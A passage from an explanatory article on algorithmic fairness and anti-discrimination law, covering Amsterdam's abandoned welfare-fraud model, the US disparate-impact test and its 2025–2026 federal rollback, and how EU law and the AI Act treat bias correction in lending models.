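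In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the other direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding real errors. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for the model, still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

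Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The training cases were very different from ordinary applications, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for the pilot. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not how they were distributed between groups. Chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. A correction that balances the groups on one set of past cases can easily overshoot on a new set of this size.

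In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. Members of the council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the model from the beginning, partly because they expected it to discriminate. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch applicants but had not corrected it.

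## Checking the model against discrimination law

American and European law both prohibit disparate impact and disparate treatment, and the two bans can place conflicting demands on a lender. The ban on disparate impact gives the lender a reason to measure how its model affects each group, and to change the model if the gap between groups is too wide. The ban on disparate treatment gives it a reason to keep race and sex out of its decisions, possibly including the choice of model. Since 2025, US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the first ban and have begun to read the second more broadly, so some corrections that looked prudent in 2024 now carry legal risk.

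### The three-step test applied to a loan model

The US test for disparate impact grew out of *Griggs*, the 1971 case about high-school diplomas. In 1991 Congress wrote the test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how courts have applied the same three-step test to housing under the Fair Housing Act and to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

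The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The debt lender in the opening example accepts 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 52 points. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests a problem. B's rate is half of A's, which is below that threshold.

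But the claimant also has to say what caused the gap. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most of the better jobs went to white people, and the Supreme Court told them to identify the specific hiring practices responsible. For the debt lender, the practice is the cut-off on debt. A claimant could rarely isolate one feature in a model with hundreds, but Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice if nobody can separate its parts.

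The lender must then justify the practice. Title VII requires an employer to show that a practice is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". Housing law has required a substantial and legitimate interest, and credit law a legitimate business need. The debt rule would probably pass under any of these standards, because people with high debt default three times as often and the rule earns the lender 60,000, compared with 20,000 if it accepted everyone. The requirement to have a landline would fail, because it turns away 24 low-debt applicants who would earn the lender an average of 500 each. A lender that trained on a biased label has a less obvious weakness, which is that it can show that its score predicts its own records but not that it predicts repayment.

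Even a justified practice is unlawful if the claimant shows that the lender could have served the same purpose with less disparity. If debt is the only feature, every way of narrowing the gap costs the lender money. But suppose the lender could buy records of rent payments, and half of the high-debt applicants in each group have paid their rent reliably. The reliable payers default 10% of the time and the other half 50%. Accepting the reliable payers would add 10 loans in A and 30 in B. The gap would fall from 40 points to 20, and profit would rise by 20,000 before the cost of the records.

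If the records cost 100 for each of the 80 high-debt applicants, the lender has no good reason to refuse the alternative. If they cost 300, its profit falls to 56,000, and the case depends on how good an alternative has to be. Some courts require it to be "equally effective", while others accept "comparably effective". The Supreme Court adopted the stricter wording in *Wards Cove* on 5 June 1989. Congress responded by tying the concept to the law as it had stood on 4 June, but that law was also unclear. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative may perform slightly worse and cost something. That seems the better reading, because Congress chose the law from before *Wards Cove*.

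### Whether firms have a duty to search

A claimant usually doesn't have the lender's data, which they need to propose a better model. Black and colleagues therefore argue that the law should require firms to search for less discriminatory models before they use one that has a disparate impact. They say that a less discriminatory model almost always exists because of model multiplicity, and that a developer who is already comparing candidate models can include the gap between groups with little extra work. Under their proposal, a firm would have to show that it had made a reasonable search to establish business necessity in the second step.

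They find some support in older law. A federal appeals court held in 1971 that an employer must show there is no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should make a reasonable effort to find such an alternative. A 1993 case concerned a pizza company that required its drivers to be clean-shaven, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The court required the company to prove that no effective alternative policy existed. The company could not, because a medical exemption would have been easy to grant.

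The main objection is that Congress expressly gave the claimant the burden of showing an alternative. The US housing department did the same in its 2013 rules, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet addressed the duty they propose. Their claim that a better model almost always exists needs qualifying, because improvements found in one set of records can disappear in the next. They also concede that an accurate model leaves less room for improvement.

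Neither point defeats the proposal as policy. A firm can document a reasonable search without proving that nothing better exists, much as the Upstart monitor did. But the argument overstates what US law already requires, and the gap has widened since 2025. Another objection is that the duty would push firms to choose models by their racial results, which some lawyers regard as discrimination in itself.

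### What the US government changed in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to the National Association of Realtors, the order also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

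A year later, on 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the ECOA, published a rule that removes the "effects test" from its regulations. The rule, in force since 21 July, also states that the ECOA allows no disparate-impact claims. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

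In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, issued two opinions. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not create such liability. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the ECOA, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. In October the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

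Housing regulation has changed more slowly. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact regulations, and in an August document it still described this as a proposal.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and others sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit against it on 29 October, in federal court in Massachusetts.

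### The agencies' reasons and their critics' replies

The case against disparate impact in lending rests mainly on the wording of the ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It said courts should read a discrimination statute to cover disparate impact when the text refers to the consequences of actions, not only to the mindset of the people acting, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act both contain a catch-all phrase that refers to consequences, such as Title VII's ban on practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids a creditor to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Office of Legal Counsel reads this to require that the trait was a conscious factor in the decision.

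NFHA (2026) argues in its complaint that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. The old 1977 regulation cited evidence that Congress had intended an effects test, and several courts accepted claims based on that test. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center adds that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in AI-based products. A ban limited to conscious discrimination would rarely cover discrimination by a learning algorithm.

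The agencies have a serious argument on the text alone, and the Supreme Court has never decided the point. But the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that it advised the CFPB in 2018 that the opposite reading was reasonable. It explains that courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation, but since the 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling they look for the single best one. Judges hearing the new lawsuits therefore do not have to defer to the CFPB's latest interpretation.

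The agencies' broader argument is constitutional. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears a lawsuit may balance its workforce by race to be safe. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a government that creates this pressure is indirectly causing racial discrimination. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent. Under its approach, an employer could defend a practice by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful, and the claimant would have to prove that an alternative works just as well. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* adds practical complaints. Regulators often don't know borrowers' race and guess it from surnames and addresses, a method whose critics report high error rates for minorities. A finding of discrimination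 also carries the stigma of racism even when nobody meant any harm.

The critics' best reply is that a disparity alone has never been enough for liability under the test. The debt lender's 40-point gap is lawful if debt matters to repayment and nobody can propose a better rule. The National Women's Law Center (2026) accordingly says that Title VII targets unjustified harm. In 2015 the Supreme Court took the danger of quotas seriously, and it kept the claim but added safeguards.

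On Title VII, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. Congress explicitly wrote disparate impact into the statute, and "business necessity" means little if any "helpful" practice can meet that defence. The office also relies on *Wards Cove* to require that an alternative be equally effective, although Congress chose to apply the law as it stood the day before that decision. The office's constitutional concern is more substantial. Justice Scalia predicted in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to resolve the conflict between disparate impact and equal protection, and in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Court limited a similar results-based test in voting law to cases that strongly suggest intent.

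### What a claimant can still use

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that an agency can stop enforcing a statute but can't repeal it. Private claimants can still sue and win in court.

| Field | Federal agencies in December 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Title VII) | The EEOC is preparing to withdraw its guidelines | Disparate impact in the text of the statute, private suits and state law |
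| Housing and mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | HUD has proposed deleting its regulations | The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, private suits and state law |
| Other credit (ECOA) | The CFPB rejects disparate-impact claims, and the FTC has stopped bringing them | Private suits, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading, and state law |

A lender's legal risk therefore depends on its product. Mortgages fall under the Fair Housing Act as well as the ECOA, so a lender must still justify disparities in its mortgage model. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that if HUD deletes its regulations, courts will decide such cases without them. A lender that offers only car loans or credit cards faces less risk under federal law. The ECOA protects creditors who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, and this may cover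 a lender that relied on the CFPB in 2026.

Several states still recognise disparate impact, including California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, according to Leung (2026), writing for a compliance vendor. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated decisions. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a case about an automated system.

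In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. A national lender that stops testing because federal agencies have lost interest could face the same allegation in several states.

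### When a correction becomes disparate treatment

Measuring a gap requires knowing or estimating S, but it changes nobody's treatment, and hardly anyone regards it as discrimination. Separate thresholds are at the other extreme because they openly treat applicants differently by group. Title VII expressly forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on job tests by race or sex. Credit law used to leave some room for special-purpose credit programmes, which lend on particular terms to disadvantaged groups. But under the CFPB's new rule, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, sex or national origin to decide who qualifies for these programmes.

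Most corrections fall between these extremes. Scholars still dispute whether training with S and then withholding it is disparate treatment, and Prince and Schwarcz disagree with Yang and Dobbie on this point. The method is especially risky in credit because federal rules forbid lenders to consider race in a system that evaluates applicants and generally prevent them from collecting data on race outside mortgage lending.

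Choosing a model because its gap is smaller is harder to classify. The finished model may never have received S, and every applicant faces the same rule. Black and colleagues recommend this approach partly for legal reasons, since a developer can use S to test the candidate models without using it to train them. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. But the Court also said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race.

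That distinction suggests that a lender should finish its search for a model before it scores real applicants, while nobody has yet been promised a loan that the choice could take away. If it replaces a model after telling people they qualify, those who lose their loans can identify themselves and say why they lost them.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, stating that even neutral steps are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group who are "balanced down". Read literally, this covers a lender that picks the model with the smaller racial gap. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, which treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good alternative as a sign of discrimination. An employer could then be suspected of discrimination for refusing the alternative and held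 liable for adopting it to narrow the gap.

According to a less controversial part of the office's ECOA opinion, a creditor who picks a neutral trait because it correlates with race is discriminating intentionally, just as if it had used race. This presumably applies whichever group the creditor wants to help. A fairness constraint that works without S can favor people with long hair or an address in the east of the city because those traits are evidence of group membership. A developer who knowingly uses such a model may have trouble describing it as neutral.

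The safest corrections are the ones a lender can defend without mentioning race. Dropping the landline requirement and buying rent records at 100 each both make money, and replacing a biased label helps the model predict what the lender wants to know. All three can narrow a gap, and the lender would have good reason to make them even if there were no gap.

### What Students for Fair Admissions changed

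In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which gave some weight to applicants' race. The Court found that the universities' aims were too vague for a court to measure, that the programmes had no end point, and that race worked against some applicants. It reasoned that when places are limited, an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another. Likewise, if a lender has money for only 100 loans, favouring one applicant puts another at a disadvantage.

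The ruling binds public bodies under the Constitution and institutions that receive federal money under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It did not interpret Title VII or the ECOA, which already forbade private employers and lenders to use race in individual decisions. Group thresholds were therefore unlikely to survive a legal challenge even before 2023. The ruling mainly made it much harder to defend a racial preference on grounds of diversity, and it encouraged challenges to practices that take race into account less directly. A 2025 decision, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, helps such challengers by confirming that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a disparate-treatment claim under Title VII.

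*Students for Fair Admissions* did not decide whether an institution may use neutral means to change its racial mix. Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, had dropped its entrance test and reserved places for the best pupils of each local middle school, partly to admit a more diverse class. An appeals court upheld the policy, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Office of Legal Counsel cites Justice Alito's dissent from that refusal, among other authorities, for its view that neutral steps with a racial purpose are discriminatory. That view may become law, but the Court has not yet adopted it for jobs or credit. A US lender that selects models partly by their racial gap therefore takes a legal risk that is hard to measure.

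### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law divides the subject differently, because direct discrimination does not require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch employer refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The employer had nothing against women, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

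*Dekker* also shows that a proxy counts as the attribute itself when the feature is inseparable from the protected group. A lender that penalised applicants for having taken maternity leave would be discriminating directly, whatever its algorithm had found. When a feature is less closely tied to a group, as most are, the Court looks at the reason for the practice. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters at least six metres up in a district where mostly Roma people lived, and at about head height elsewhere. The Court said that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, and left that finding to the Bulgarian court. The complainant was a shopkeeper who was not Roma, so a lender that marks down a postcode can wrong everyone who lives there, including people outside the protected group.

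Correlation alone does not establish discrimination, however. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish car-finance company demanded extra identification from customers born outside the EU and its close partners. The Court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination, because a country of birth does not by itself establish someone's ethnic origin. These cases leave the legal status of the typical machine-learning proxy unclear. Together, sixty shopping signals can identify a group almost perfectly, but none is inseparable from it on its own, and nobody at the lender chose them for an ethnic reason.

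The classification matters because accuracy seldom excuses direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices based on sound statistics. The European Commission's guidance on the ruling still allows insurers to use a risk factor that correlates with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right. By the same reasoning, the weight of 2 on debt in the loan example would be acceptable, but the extra 0.6 would be questionable.

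Under European law, a firm can justify indirect discrimination, but once a claimant has established facts that suggest it, the firm must prove that its practice was necessary for a legitimate aim, as Meta had to in the Dutch case about job advertisements. A practice is hardly necessary if an equally good and less harmful one was available. Defendants in Europe therefore already bear much of the burden that Black and colleagues want US law to impose, so a European lender has a practical reason to keep records of its search for less harmful alternatives.

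EU law prohibits discrimination by race and sex in employment and in access to goods and services, but it covers age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment. Many member states go further. EU law also leaves little room for setting different thresholds for different groups. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court allowed a public employer to prefer women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented, as long as it considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred less qualified candidates. A lender could cite *Marschall* by analogy to defend how it breaks ties, but a lower threshold for one group looks more like the rule rejected in *Abrahamsson*.

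### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

EU data protection law also makes it harder for a European lender to measure or correct ethnic bias, because it generally prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, though not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Their developers may use the prohibited data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, pass it to nobody else and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

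In Amsterdam, the bias of a corrected model reversed in live use. A developer who has deleted the data, as the duty to delete requires, can't detect such a reversal without collecting the data again.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Their agreement would also extend the permission to cover the use of sensitive data in other AI systems, with the same test of strict necessity. A lender that can't yet rely on the permission can ask a sample of borrowers for explicit consent. The Act doesn't change what counts as discrimination, so a developer who may lawfully use ethnicity to correct a model still can't use it to decide who gets a loan.

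### Legal risk of each step

| Step | US: disparate treatment | US: disparate impact | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop S | Low, unless someone picks a feature because it stands in for S | Remains for jobs, mortgages and under some state laws | Indirect discrimination remains possible, and direct discrimination if a feature is inseparable from S |
| Train with S, then withhold it | Disputed, and high in credit | Falls if the gap narrows | Probably low under discrimination law, but data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity |
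| Search, and choose the model with the smaller gap | Uncertain for race, and lower if the lender uses S only for testing and chooses before scoring anyone | Low, and the search is useful evidence | Low, and the search helps to show necessity |
| Set group thresholds | High, and expressly unlawful for job tests | Low, but this is no defence to a disparate-treatment claim | High, outside narrow exceptions for positive action |
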